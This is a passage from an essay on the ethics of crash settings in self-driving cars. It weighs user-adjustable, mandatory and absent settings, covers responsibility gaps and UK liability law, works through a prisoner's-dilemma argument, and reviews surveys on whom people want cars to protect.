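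### Someone to answer for the outcome

Contissa and colleagues show how a user might escape punishment. Another defence of adjustable settings, *Customizable Ethics Settings for Building Resilience and Narrowing the Responsibility Gap* (Soltanzadeh, Galliott and Jevglevskaja, 2020), gives two arguments for letting users choose. The second addresses the opposite worry, that nobody will be responsible when an autonomous machine hurts someone.

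Soltanzadeh and colleagues' first argument is about resilience. Engineers cannot prevent every failure of a transport system, so somebody must also decide what to protect when prevention fails. They count delays and pollution as failures, so their settings include taking the lowest-emission route and stopping for an animal, as well as protecting passengers in a crash. They accept that a mandatory setting could manage failures too, but they argue that a customisable one also respects the user's autonomy. Because they consider autonomy valuable in itself, at least one core social value is protected whatever the user selects.

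This is close to Millar's argument and has the same problem concerning people outside the car. Soltanzadeh and colleagues would let regulators ban racist and sexist settings because they think the duty to protect others from harm outweighs the duty to respect the user's autonomy. The same duty would seem to count against a setting that favours passengers, which is one of their examples of what a user might choose.

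The second argument concerns the *responsibility gap*, which they define as a case where nobody can be responsible for a harm even though it is reasonable to look for someone who is. It is reasonable to look when the outcome matters morally and people could have controlled the incident. They imagine a region where thunderstorms are so rare, and lightning rods so expensive, that society agrees not to require the rods. Lightning then strikes a building and kills several people. Nobody is responsible for the deaths, although people could have prevented them with a rod, because the builder had no duty to install one, the decision not to require rods was justified on the evidence, and no rod malfunctioned.

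Soltanzadeh and colleagues fear that autonomous cars will create similar gaps in responsibility if society lets manufacturers sell them without considering their moral implications. In a crash, the manufacturer would have broken no requirement and the user would have had no control. With adjustable settings, the manufacturer would be responsible for providing them and the user for the one she chose.

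They extend the argument to autonomous weapons. The law of armed conflict allows soldiers to use lethal force against enemy combatants as a first resort, but it may still be ethically wrong to kill an enemy they could incapacitate at no extra risk to their own side. A military could program this stricter standard into a weapon's settings, and the operator or commander who chose those settings would be responsible for their intended effects.

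The argument shows that somebody should make the decision and be answerable for it, but not that the user should be the one. In the lightning example, a law requiring builders to install rods would close the gap without anyone asking the tenants. Likewise, a state that imposed a mandatory ethics setting, or a manufacturer with a legal duty to choose carefully, could answer for how cars behave in crashes. Unlike a passenger, the commander in the weapon case already has a place in a chain of command that gives him authority and holds him to account.

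In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher argues that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome, and that an advantage of autonomous machines is that they let people embrace some of them. A father who chose egoistic mode and later learned that his car had killed a child to save him would have to live with that choice. A car without the setting would have spared him that, and it is not obvious that he or anyone else would be worse off.

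### Premeditated harm

Lin objected to giving users this new responsibility in 2014. He warned that an ethics setting might relieve the manufacturer of responsibility only by making users solely responsible for an injury or death. That would shift the responsibility without bringing anyone closer to meeting it. Since a user can foresee that her setting may hurt someone, the injury may also count as premeditated. The Conversation's *Self-driving cars need 'adjustable ethics' set by owners*, published the same month, treated the transfer as an advantage because it would protect manufacturers from being sued over their cars' actions.

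Defenders of adjustable settings can reply that the settings are meant to make users answerable. Soltanzadeh and colleagues observe that a human driver in an emergency has no time to deliberate, so her action is closer to a reaction than a decision. A setting lets her reflect first. People who decide after reflection whom to endanger should answer for that choice, and knowing that they will may make them choose less selfishly.

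That is a reasonable reply to Lin, but it weakens the necessity defence. One reason to excuse a driver who saves himself is that few people could do otherwise with death a second away. Someone choosing a crash setting in his driveway is under no such pressure. Because his choice is more deliberate, it is easier to hold him responsible for it and harder to excuse him.

He could answer that the danger is present when the car acts on his instruction. If he had been able to shout "save me" in the last second, the law might have excused him, and he only recorded the same instruction earlier. This argument is persuasive for the one-pedestrian crash, where either he or the pedestrian must die, but much less so for a dial set to 0.95. Few people would call it proportionate to kill someone for certain to avoid a one-in-ten risk.

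The argument may also be circular. The user is supposed to choose because she will be responsible for the outcome, but a passenger asleep in the back seat isn't responsible for how her car behaves in a crash until somebody gives her the choice. Her responsibility then results from her authority to choose, so it can't be the reason for giving her that authority. In the analysis by Contissa and colleagues, the passenger differs from the programmer in that her own life is in danger, and Millar had already relied on that difference.

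### Choosing months in advance

If a user selects a setting in March and her car, following it, kills a cyclist in October, deciding early doesn't remove her responsibility. A man who rigs a shotgun to fire when his door opens is responsible for shooting the next visitor. Even if he was asleep at the time and had never met the visitor, he knew what the trap would do to whoever came in.

A user may understand that her car will favour her in a crash, but not how often the setting will matter or how the software estimates the risks. A software update could also change those estimates, so that the same setting produces different behaviour. By contrast, someone who picks one of Tesla's faster speed profiles can feel the difference on every trip.

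Her control is limited too. Soltanzadeh and colleagues cite the principle that people can be morally judged for an outcome only to the extent that it depends on factors they control. She controls $x$, but the car's sensors and software supply $p$ and $q$, and the software also chose the car's speed as it approached the cyclist. If the software estimated the cyclist's risk at 0.7 when it was really 0.9, a car set to 0.6 might go straight on when the passenger's own rule required it to swerve. She should not be held responsible for that error.

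The formula offers a way to separate her contribution from the software's. An investigator could rerun the recorded crash with an impartial setting and see whether the car would have acted differently. If the passenger's risk is 0.5, a car set to 0.6 acts differently from an impartial one only when the third party's risk is between 0.5 and 0.75. If the third party's risk was 0.7, her setting changed what the car did. If it was 0.4, both cars would have gone straight on, so her selfishness did not cause the death. She would be answerable for only a narrow range of crashes, but her responsibility for those would be fairly clear.

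A manufacturer may prefer a simpler solution, such as having the user tick a box to accept responsibility. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* examines more generally whether certain people could take responsibility for AI-caused harm simply by performing a speech act. Even if some people can, a user who ticks the box without understanding how the setting weighs one person's risk against another's has agreed to take the blame for a decision that she barely made.

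### Liability when the occupant is not the driver

The argument from responsibility also depends on what occupants are legally responsible for, and British legislation is moving criminal liability away from them. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates the role of *user-in-charge*, a person who sits where she could take control of an authorised automated vehicle but is not controlling it while its self-driving feature is on. She commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives, and another section extends this immunity to existing driving offences under the Road Traffic Act 1988.

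She loses the immunity if she doesn't take over within the allotted time after the car prompts her to, if she leaves the car parked illegally, or if the car enters a toll road without payment. She also loses it if the feature is on somewhere it should not be because of tampering that she did or knew about. None of these exceptions refers to a setting that she chose.

A prosecutor might argue that the immunity does not apply because the Act protects someone who is the user-in-charge at the time of the act that would constitute the offence, and that act was selecting the setting, which she did at home weeks earlier. The Act also says she is not treated as having brought about the vehicle's behaviour if she did not "in fact" do so, but her choice of setting arguably did bring it about. However, the immunity also covers acts that result from something the vehicle did while she was in charge,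 so the argument might well fail.

Under Part 1 of the Act, every authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. When nobody on board needs to be ready to take over, a licensed operator is to be responsible for detecting and responding to problems on the journey. If whoever is responsible for the outcome should make the choice, these companies have a better claim to it than the passenger. If one of them offered an Ethical Knob, the passenger could select egoistic mode with little fear of prosecution for a driving offence, so she would have the choice without the liability that was supposed to justify it.

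None of this protects anyone yet. The government cannot authorise a vehicle until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles, and nobody can be a user-in-charge without an authorised vehicle. In October 2026, techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* reported that officials still had to analyse responses to the draft statement and finalise it. The government aims to implement the whole Act in 2027, according to Mondaq's *A Guide For Businesses Considering Self-driving Fleets*. The self-driving taxis that Uber and Wayve introduced in London on 3 September 2026 carry a licensed safety driver.

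Civil liability falls under a separate law, in force since April 2021. As 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains, when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victims directly and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. The insurer might try to recover it from a passenger whose setting caused the injury. That would fit the scheme of Contissa and colleagues, in which the passenger may escape punishment but still have to pay. But the supervised London taxis may fall outside this law. Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) argues that the safety driver's presence appears to exclude the insurer's strict liability, though this depends on how the vehicle is operating.

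The UK's draft safety principles may rule out an adjustable crash setting. National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* (2026) reports that a self-driving vehicle should seek to minimise risk to its occupants and other road users, and avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users. An egoistic setting would have difficulty meeting that standard because it shifts risk onto pedestrians and cyclists. An altruistic setting might also fail, since the draft appears to count occupants among the road users it protects and makes no exception for occupants who volunteer for more risk.

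## Limits set by the people outside the vehicle

The British draft principles would probably stop a passenger from shifting risk onto pedestrians. The simplest justification for such a limit is consent. A pedestrian at a crossing, like the child in the tunnel problem, has not agreed to the approaching car's ethics setting, and she would probably have refused one that favours the passenger.

A pedestrian who steps off the kerb accepts some of the risks of traffic. She knows that brakes fail and that a frightened driver may swerve towards her to save himself. But few people can get through a week without crossing a road, so crossing is poor evidence of what she is willing to accept. It is even poorer evidence that she accepts a preference that a stranger selected for a vehicle at home and that she had no way of discovering.

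If drivers needed the actual consent of everyone they endangered, nobody could drive. Bracanović takes a weaker requirement from the Kantian philosopher Onora O'Neill, that people may use one another as long as everyone involved either agrees to the arrangement or would presumably agree to it. A customer uses a delivery driver to get a pizza, the driver uses the customer to earn a wage, and neither has a complaint. But the customer can't presume that the driver would agree to be run over to keep the customer's car from crashing into a truck.

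### Objections to personal settings

Kant forbids using a person *merely* as a means, and Bracanović thinks a passenger breaks this rule if he programs his car to sacrifice anyone else to save him. He compares this passenger to a plane-crash survivor on a desert island who kills a sleeping survivor and eats him. English judges convicted Dudley and Stephens for something very similar.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the passenger in the tunnel problem harms the child without using her. The hungry survivor needs the other man's body and would have starved alone on the island, but the passenger would have driven through the tunnel safely if the child had stayed at home. A Kantian who objects to the passenger's setting therefore has to object to the harm. The point about presumed consent still holds, since the child wouldn't agree to be run over, just as the other man wouldn't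 agree to be eaten.

Bracanović also objects that acting from selfish motives is the opposite of acting morally. This objection assumes that personal settings would be mostly selfish. He cites a poll, taken from Millar, in which 64 per cent of participants said they would sacrifice a child to save themselves, and survey findings that people approve of cars that minimise deaths but have a personal incentive to ride in cars that protect them. This is reasonable evidence that many settings would be selfish. But a sizeable minority in the poll did not put themselves first, and an objection to selfishness gives no reason to forbid their settings.

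People may also be less selfish when nobody is certain to die. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, showed German participants a self-driving car travelling between two other road users and let each participant move it left or right in 99 small steps. The middle position gave the lowest overall chance of a collision. Moving the car towards one road user raised the chance of hitting that one and lowered the chance of hitting the other. Any collision would kill everyone involved. On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people inside, although this made a crash more likely. They moved it about as far when they imagined riding in it, even though they would then share the extra risk.

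The sacrifice was small, about two steps for each additional passenger in the fuller vehicle, and giving up a little safety is much easier in an online task than in a real car. Only 1,807 of the 4,104 people recruited passed the two comprehension questions and took part, which may have made the sample less representative. But the result is plausible. Krügel and Uhl note that someone may be much more willing to rescue a child from a burning building if she thinks she has a chance of surviving. A car's choices will usually involve risks rather than certain deaths, so polls about certain death may exaggerate how selfish passengers would be.

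Bracanović assumes selfish settings in the utilitarian objections too. Utilitarians want each person to weigh their own happiness against other people's as impartially as a disinterested spectator would, and a car that puts its passenger first is not impartial. It would also kill more people in the long run, because it would sacrifice any number of strangers to save one occupant. A legislator who cares little for Kant or Mill could still object to these additional deaths, and perhaps a passenger who cares only about himself could too.

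### The prisoner's dilemma

In 2017, Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued that a mandatory setting would be in passengers' own interest. They compared the choice of settings to a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but everyone is worse off if all act selfishly than if all cooperate. Here, a passenger cooperates by choosing a setting that minimises deaths and acts selfishly by choosing one that protects the people in her car.

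Pan (2022) summarises the arithmetic from their article in a set of slides, *Autonomous cars*. Three people travel in two cars, each person equally likely to be in either. The expected number of deaths is 1 under a mandatory harm-minimising setting and 1.5 under selfish settings, so each person's chance of dying is one in three under the mandatory setting and one in two under selfish ones.

The structure is easier to see in a more lopsided crash, illustrated here with invented numbers. One person is in a car and three others are in its way, and either the one or the three must die. Everyone is equally likely to be in any of the four places. The table gives one person's chance of dying in each such crash, depending on her own setting and everyone else's.

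| Her own setting | Other cars minimise deaths | Other cars protect their occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Minimises deaths | 1/4 | 1 |
| Protects the occupant | 0 | 3/4 |

If every car minimises deaths, she dies only when she is the lone occupant, which happens a quarter of the time. If every car protects its occupant, she dies whenever she is one of the three people outside, which happens three quarters of the time. A lone defector, whose car is the only one that protects its occupant, never dies, because her own car saves her when she is inside it and other people's cars spare her when she is not. A lone cooperator always dies, because her own car sacrifices her and other people's cars put their occupants first.

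A passenger who chooses the selfish setting lowers her risk by 1/4, whatever the others do. If everyone reasons this way, everyone faces a risk of 3/4 when they could have had 1/4. Pan's slides describe Johanna, who has a strong reason to privately switch her own car to the selfish setting even though she believes everyone else has chosen to minimise harm. Gogoll and Müller, whom Bracanović quotes at length, expect that even well-meaning passengers would eventually notice that selfish ones were taking advantage of them, and would switch too.

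When the same people play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, they can sometimes sustain cooperation by punishing defectors. That would be difficult on the road, where strangers rarely meet twice and nobody can see another car's setting. Gogoll and Müller therefore want the state to impose a binding industry standard that requires manufacturers to use a setting that minimises harm for everyone affected.

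The table assumes that passengers care only about their own survival. Suppose instead that a passenger counts a stranger's death as a fraction $w$ of her own. When she is the lone occupant, a selfish setting saves her life at the cost of three others, so she prefers it only if

$$3w < 1, \quad \text{that is,} \quad w < \tfrac{1}{3}$$

She has to value her own life at more than three times a stranger's, which means any setting above 0.75 on the dial that Contissa and colleagues imagined. A passenger who chose 0.6 is somewhat selfish, but her car would still sacrifice her to save the three. The dilemma arises only if enough people would choose a setting above 0.75. Perhaps they would, but we can't determine that from game theory.

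### Where the collective gain disappears

In the tunnel problem, there is one person on each side, so one person dies whatever the setting, and an instruction to minimise deaths doesn't determine which person the car should save. Everyone's risk is 1/2 whether all cars protect their occupants or all cars protect the people outside. Selfish settings no longer cause additional deaths, so banning them would bring no collective gain. The state might still ban them because they are unfair, but that argument doesn't depend on reducing deaths.

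More generally, if one occupant faces $n$ people outside, the reduction in risk from universal cooperation is

$$\frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{1}{n+1} = \frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

The gain is zero when $n$ is 1, a third when it is 2, and a half when it is 3. It is also zero when the car carries more people than it endangers, because both settings save the people inside. The value of a mandatory setting therefore depends on how often cars with few occupants endanger larger groups. If one in ten unavoidable crashes involved three people outside the car and one inside, and the rest involved one person in each place, the average risk would fall only from 0.525 to 0.475.

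The assumption that everyone is equally likely to fill every place matters even more. A woman who never rides in a car is always one of the three in the three-against-one crash, so she dies if cars protect their occupants and lives if they minimise deaths. She isn't in a prisoner's dilemma, because she has no setting to choose, and she gains if the state restrains everyone else. She would also want a car with five people inside to spare her when she is alone in the road, even though that wouldn't minimise deaths.

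A man who always rides alone and is never in another car's way has the opposite interests. He lives if cars protect their occupants but dies if they minimise deaths, so the mandatory setting removes his protection without benefiting him.

Most people are somewhere in between. Let $r$ be the share of these crashes in which a given person would be the lone occupant. Her risk is $r$ if all cars minimise deaths and $1-r$ if all protect their occupants, so she benefits from the mandatory setting only if $r$ is below a half. In the example everyone's $r$ is 1/4, so everyone gains. Someone who commutes alone by car and seldom walks could easily have an $r$ above a half. Pan attributes to Gogoll and Müller the claim that a mandatory setting is in everybody's considered interest, but this is false for anyone whose $r$ is above a half.

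Gogoll and Müller describe their reasoning as contractarian, so one possible reply is that people could choose the rule as if they did not know which places they would fill. That would restore the equal chances, but asking the solitary commuter to ignore the fact that she is a commuter appeals to fairness instead of self-interest. She may have good reason to accept that appeal. But the argument was supposed to work even for people who disagree about morality, including about fairness.

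The pedestrian can also argue that fairness requires more than equal chances, because she puts hardly anyone else in danger by walking. Krügel and Uhl found a little support for this idea. Their participants gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one person inside, although a collision would have killed either. The difference was clear only when the vehicle on the other side carried four or five people. Krügel and Uhl suggest that cyclists might deserve the extra room because they impose less risk on others. If so, even an impartial mandatory setting would favor people in cars too much.

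### Disagreement that is not about interests

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player wants a shorter sentence, and their separate efforts to get one defeat each other. People who argue about the tunnel problem may instead disagree about morality. One may think it wrong to steer a car into anybody, while another thinks that only the number of deaths matters, and neither is trying to save herself. It does not answer the first person's objection to say that a rule of minimising deaths would cut her risk from 3/4 to 1/4, just as it does not answer a patient who refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds to say that he would probably survive with one.

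*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) describes a crash in which a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. An autonomous car can brake, in which case he will hit and kill the crowd, or accelerate into him, which will kill him but save them. Keeling thinks the car may brake, because it is too demanding to require it to intervene and kill the man. A rule that minimised deaths would require the car to accelerate. Someone who didn't know whether she would be the motorcyclist or in the crowd would be safer under that rule, but many people would still reject it because they think killing is worse than letting die.

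Keeling also considers the objection that philosophers who use such cases are giving a moral answer to a political problem, since the values in a car's software should be a compromise among everyone with a stake in it. He denies that this is a reason to ignore the cases, but the objection does bear on Gogoll and Müller's argument. People who disagree about right and wrong still have to share the roads, so they need a way to choose rules that some of them think are wrong. Proof that a rule lowers most people's risk is useful evidence for that choice, but it doesn't end the disagreement.

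### The price of a mandatory setting

Bracanović criticizes mandatory settings as much as personal ones. He argues that mandatory settings take moral decisions away from people when lives are at stake, a worry the German Ethics Commission shares. He suggests that Kantians could call such a setting a negation of ethics, since the state would prescribe the answer and software would carry it out.

The law already forbids drivers to run people down for their own convenience, and drivers are still moral agents. The claim that a mandatory setting would take away a passenger's moral agency therefore seems exaggerated. When the setting protects people outside the car, the passenger mostly loses a power over those people's lives, which his right to self-determination barely supports.

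A mandatory rule that minimises deaths is harder to justify when passengers want less protection than it gives them. Suppose two elderly friends in a car have agreed that they would rather die than hit a child. A child runs out, and the car can either hit and kill her or crash into a wall and kill them both. Under the rule, the car hits the child, because that causes one death instead of two. The friends' own choice would have harmed only the two of them, with their agreement, but the state overrides it to save them and the child dies without having agreed to the risk.

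Bracanović adds a utilitarian objection based on fear. He recalls the philosopher Gilbert Harman's example of a healthy man who comes to hospital for routine tests and could save five dying patients if a surgeon killed him and distributed his organs. Most utilitarians would condemn the surgery because it would make people afraid of hospitals. John Harris imagined a *survival lottery*, in which a computer picks the donors at random. This would prevent favouritism, but people would still be terrified. Bracanović argues that a mandatory setting resembles both schemes, because it would kill a person who happened to cross a street at the wrong moment and was outnumbered. He expects the fear to be more widespread, since far more people use roads than would be a match for five patients who need organs. The fear would be worse still if the software considered people's age, health or criminal records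 and nobody could explain its decisions.

He also raises the obvious reply that road deaths today do not cause general terror and a mandatory setting would make them rarer. He answers that one could defend the survival lottery in the same way, and that people might care more about making their own decisions than about statistics. He then says that his point is conceptual, not a prediction of how people would feel. That concession weakens a utilitarian objection, because the harm it describes exists only if people would in fact be afraid.

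The parallel with surgery is doubtful too. Keeling compares the organ case with Philippa Foot's story of a trolley driver whose brakes fail. The driver can stay on a track where he will kill five workmen or steer onto another where he will kill one. Most people think that he may steer but that the surgeon may not operate. Foot's explanation is that the driver will kill somebody either way, whereas the surgeon must choose between killing one person and letting five die. A car about to hit three pedestrians resembles the driver. A car resembles the surgeon only if it could stay out of the accident altogether, like the one near the skidding motorcyclist. A legislature could write this distinction into the rule by requiring cars to minimise deaths only among the people they would otherwise hit.

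Pedestrians have agreed to neither a public rule nor a setting chosen privately by a stranger, so consent is not a clear reason to prefer either. Bracanović imagines experts who could freeze time during a crash and deliberate over whom to save. He thinks they would still be using people merely as means if they didn't consult those affected. But a public rule has the advantage that pedestrians can find out what it is before they cross a road and can campaign to change it, which they cannot do with a private setting.

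### Can a car have no ethics setting?

Bracanović rejects both kinds of setting and favours cars that have no rule for choosing one life over another. He accepts that an impartial mandatory setting would save more lives. But he claims that cars with no setting would do better than selfish ones, and that their moral advantage outweighs the additional deaths.

Bracanović illustrates the moral damage that settings could do with a hypothetical case from Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan. Two companies sell cars that eliminate 80 per cent of road deaths. With the first company's cars, the remaining deaths are split equally between passengers and pedestrians. With the second's, nine pedestrians die for every passenger, and customers flock to the second company. Out of every 100 deaths today, 20 would remain in either case, but 10 of the dead would be pedestrians with the first company's cars and 18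 with the second's. Bracanović discusses the case as though ethics settings would eliminate the remaining 20 deaths, and asks whether that would be worth the moral damage. In the original case, though, the second company's cars prevent no more deaths than the first's and only shift eight deaths from passengers to pedestrians.

The second company could do this without a rule for choosing between lives, for instance by having its cars approach crossings a little faster. A car with no ethics setting would then endanger pedestrians more than one with a fair setting.

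Even without an ethics setting, the software has to make trade-offs. Soltanzadeh and colleagues expect it to use learning algorithms that look for the best compromise between keeping a distance, driving smoothly and saving time. They say its decisions in a crash might seem random. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* identifies the *partially observed Markov decision process* as a likely mathematical model. A car using this model chooses the action with the best expected score, which allows for uncertainty about its surroundings. The paper argues that people should examine the functions that supply those scores, because they contain the car's value judgements.

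Keeling's example of a car that must decide how hard to brake near a crossing can be turned into simple arithmetic. The numbers here are again invented. Suppose the software estimates a 2 per cent chance that a waiting pedestrian will step out, in which case the car will hit her unless it brakes now. Let $H$ be the score for the harm of hitting her and $C$ the cost of braking hard, which includes a jolt for the passengers and a small risk that another car hits them from behind. The car brakes when

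$$0.02\,H > C, \quad \text{that is,} \quad H > 50\,C$$

The car drives on if engineers make $H$ 40 times as large as $C$, and brakes if they make it 60 times as large. Every ratio weighs her safety against the passengers' comfort and safety, and leaving her out of the calculation gives her safety a weight of zero.

A manufacturer could avoid scores and use a simple rule, such as always braking in lane, but the rule would still have predictable victims. If the three people in the earlier example are always in the car's lane and it can't stop in time, braking kills them every time, and everyone's risk is 3/4, the same as with selfish settings. If the car is equally likely to be on a course that kills its occupant or one that kills the three, the risk is 1/2. Bracanović's claim that cars with no setting would save more lives than selfish ones holds only if something like the second assumption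 is true. The first is more realistic when a car meets pedestrians, because its steel frame and airbags protect only the occupants.

Krügel and Uhl make the same point about everyday traffic, arguing that "hitting the brakes" does not avoid the ethical question. Driving exactly midway between two vehicles treats a vehicle with five people like a vehicle with one, even though it looks neutral. Their participants mostly didn't want the two vehicles treated alike.

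Bracanović could answer that he never promised neutral results. A rule to brake in lane differs from a rule to save the passenger because it does not refer to anyone's worth, even if most of its victims are pedestrians. This difference explains why people would find a setting that sorted them by age more insulting than a braking rule. But it matters less once engineers know who dies under the braking rule. If Lin is right that a foreseen injury may count as premeditated, they cannot claim to have made no choice. Pedestrians endangered by the rule also have little reason to take comfort in the fact that it does not judge their worth.

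Besides, requiring every car to have no ethics setting would also be a state mandate. The two elderly friends could not choose to hit the wall in such a car, and nobody would have asked for the child's consent. Bracanović's objections from autonomy and consent therefore apply to his own proposal. His trilemma amounts to the question of whether users may choose at all and, if they may not, what the common rule should be.

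### Mandated defaults with limited control

Formosa rejects the first of those alternatives as too stark. His hybrid of mandated defaults and limited user control draws on research into *choice architecture*, or how the presentation of options affects what people choose. The best-known finding is that many people stay with whatever option applies if they do nothing. When employers enrol new staff in a pension scheme unless they opt out, many more become members than when staff have to opt in, although both groups have the same options.

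Changing a default takes effort, and people may see the default as a recommendation. Both could affect someone setting up a new car. But many people find pensions boring, whereas a buyer may have strong feelings about whether her car would kill her. A salesman could also offer to change the setting in the showroom. The evidence from pensions gives good reason to expect that some buyers would keep a default that minimises deaths, but a regulator can't use it to work out how many.

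The three-against-one example shows how much the number matters. Let $d$ be the share of people who switch from the default to a setting that protects them. The average person's risk is then

$$\frac{1-d}{4} + \frac{3d}{4} = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{d}{2}$$

If a tenth of people switch away from the default, the average risk rises only from 0.25 to 0.30, so a default that most people keep preserves most of the collective gain. But the risk is shared unfairly, because those who switch face a risk of 0.075, compared with 0.325 for everyone else. The switchers make themselves safer by putting the majority at greater risk, and the majority still has just as much incentive to switch.

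A default alone therefore leaves the prisoner's dilemma in place, so the limits on user control matter more than the default. If the car doesn't offer a setting that favours its occupants, pedestrians are safe from such settings even if every user changes the default. The default then mainly protects the users, for example by ensuring that nobody gives up her own protection because she tapped the wrong button or never opened the menu.

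Soltanzadeh and colleagues also allow a combination in which regulators decide which settings are fixed and which are adjustable. They compare the regulators' limits to seat belt laws, which make people slightly uncomfortable in order to save lives. But a seat belt mainly protects whoever wears it, while these limits exist to protect others, so a law against drink-driving would be a closer comparison. The difference affects how far regulators may go. If the limits were like seat belt laws, regulators could also stop the two friends from choosing the wall, in order to protect the friends themselves.

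If the limits exist to protect people who have not agreed to the risk, the limits should apply only to choices that endanger those people. Users could still choose a scenic route, a gentler driving style, or a larger gap to the car in front. They could lower their own priority in a crash if everyone on board had agreed and no child was with them. They could not raise their own priority, set a following distance shorter than the default, or pick out groups of strangers for worse treatment. Soltanzadeh and colleagues suggest that users might choose between the quickest route and the one with the lowest emissions. That choice seems harmless unless the quickest route is a shortcut past a school, in which case it endangers others and the limits should apply.

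The test for a user's choice is whether it puts anyone outside the car at more risk than the default would. Engineers can estimate this from simulations and crash records without settling which moral theory is right. But they can't determine how small an increase is acceptable, and banning every increase would forbid almost every detour, so somebody has to set a tolerance, as legislatures already do when they choose a speed limit.

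What a user may choose also depends heavily on the default, which somebody has to set. The owner in the earlier example, whose car now drives at 80 per cent of the speed limit, wants to switch back to the full limit. If the slower speed is the mandated default, her choice endangers pedestrians and fails the test. If the full limit is the default, she may drive at it without asking anyone, and slowing down is an optional kindness. Her reasons and the danger to pedestrians are the same in both cases, so whoever sets the default largely decides what she may do, and decides it for the pedestrians too.

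## What surveys and interviews show about users choosing

Whoever sets the default decides a great deal, so it would help to know whom people want to set it. Researchers have more often asked which setting people prefer, or whether they would buy a car with a different one. People can answer both questions without having a view on who should choose.

### Who people say should decide

In a reader poll from June 2014, the Open Roboethics Initiative, a think tank that studies robot design and policy, described the tunnel problem, told readers to imagine they were the passenger, and asked who should determine how the car responds. According to *If a death by an autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?*, 44 per cent chose the passenger, 33 per cent lawmakers, and 12 per cent the manufacturer or designer.

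This poll is weak evidence. Only about 113 people took part, 93 of them men, and all had volunteered for a poll about robot ethics. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine points on the share who chose the passenger, so the passenger's lead over lawmakers could easily be due to chance. Millar also helped with the poll, and his Robohub article arguing that drivers should decide linked to it, so some respondents had probably just read the case for that answer. Nobody was asked to answer as the child's parent.

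Robohub's *My (autonomous) car, my safety* (2014) reports that 55 per cent of the reasons for letting passengers decide were about their freedom to make life-and-death decisions. Another 10 per cent were about owning the car, and only 12 per cent were about passengers being the people most affected, which is the reason Millar relies on most. Since about fifty people chose the passenger, perhaps six of them gave that reason. People who chose lawmakers wanted impartial decisions, democratic legitimacy, or cars that all behave alike, and most who chose manufacturers cited their expertise. One respondent suggested that people already make a moral choice when they buy one manufacturer's car instead of another's, although that is only true if buyers can find out how the cars differ.

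It is also unclear why a respondent votes for the passenger. She may simply want a car that does what she would do, or she may think that every passenger is entitled to choose, including those whose settings would appal her. Only the second view supports user authority, and the poll didn't measure which one people held. There is some reason to suspect the first, since *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles* reports an experiment in which 34 participants rated a car's decision as much more acceptable when it matched their own. People who like having their way may favour passenger choice without having thought about the other passengers.

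*Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* reports another experiment, in which participants judged decisions by an AI less permissible overall than decisions by a human driver. The paper concludes that they wanted human drivers to keep the authority to make moral decisions. That conclusion goes too far, because people can disapprove of how a machine decides without having a view on who should instruct it. Choosing a setting months in advance as a passenger also differs from making the decision as a driver.

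### What people would choose

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of 1,928 Americans in total, recruited through the task website Mechanical Turk and paid 25 cents each. In the first survey, 76 per cent of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, which varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100, only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved. Most people therefore seem to side with the passenger in the tunnel problem, but against him when he is heavily outnumbered.

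Participants were less keen to ride in a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more people. The third survey asked them to imagine themselves in the car with another person, such as a family member. On a scale up to 100, their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them both to minimise deaths was 19, compared with 50 for a car that would protect them. In the fourth, participants divided 100 points between several ways of programming a car. They gave a car that would kill its passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for other people to have, but 33 as a car to buy. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, and it has the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma.

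Sui (2023), in *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, found a similar gap among 460 people surveyed in China, whose preferences about how to design the cars differed significantly from their preferences about which to buy. However, Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2017), in a commentary also called *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, argued that the American scenarios gave participants only partial information and that the purchase questions did not fully measure their willingness to buy. Even the self-protective car scored only 50, so many participants may not have wanted a driverless car of any kind.

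A later study, *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues, 2022), analysed survey answers from 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan. Respondents could choose a car that always saves the most lives, always saves its occupants, always saves pedestrians, or picks at random. They first chose a car for themselves, then chose again while imagining a young family member who would often be a passenger, and once more while imagining one who would often be a pedestrian.

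| What respondents chose | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular setting for all cars | Most lives, 55% | Pedestrians, 55% |
| Most popular setting for their own car | Most lives, 46% | Pedestrians, 57% |
| Occupants first, no family member mentioned | 23% | 16% |
| Occupants first, young relative often a passenger | 57% | 40% |
| Pedestrians first, no family member mentioned | 23% | 57% |
| Pedestrians first, young relative often a pedestrian | 50% | 74% |

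When no relative was mentioned, fewer than a quarter of respondents in either country chose to put the occupants first, and most Japanese respondents wanted a car that would put the occupants last. These figures cast doubt on Bracanović's assumption that most personal settings would be selfish. But adding a single sentence about a child in the car more than doubled the share who chose putting the occupants first in both countries.

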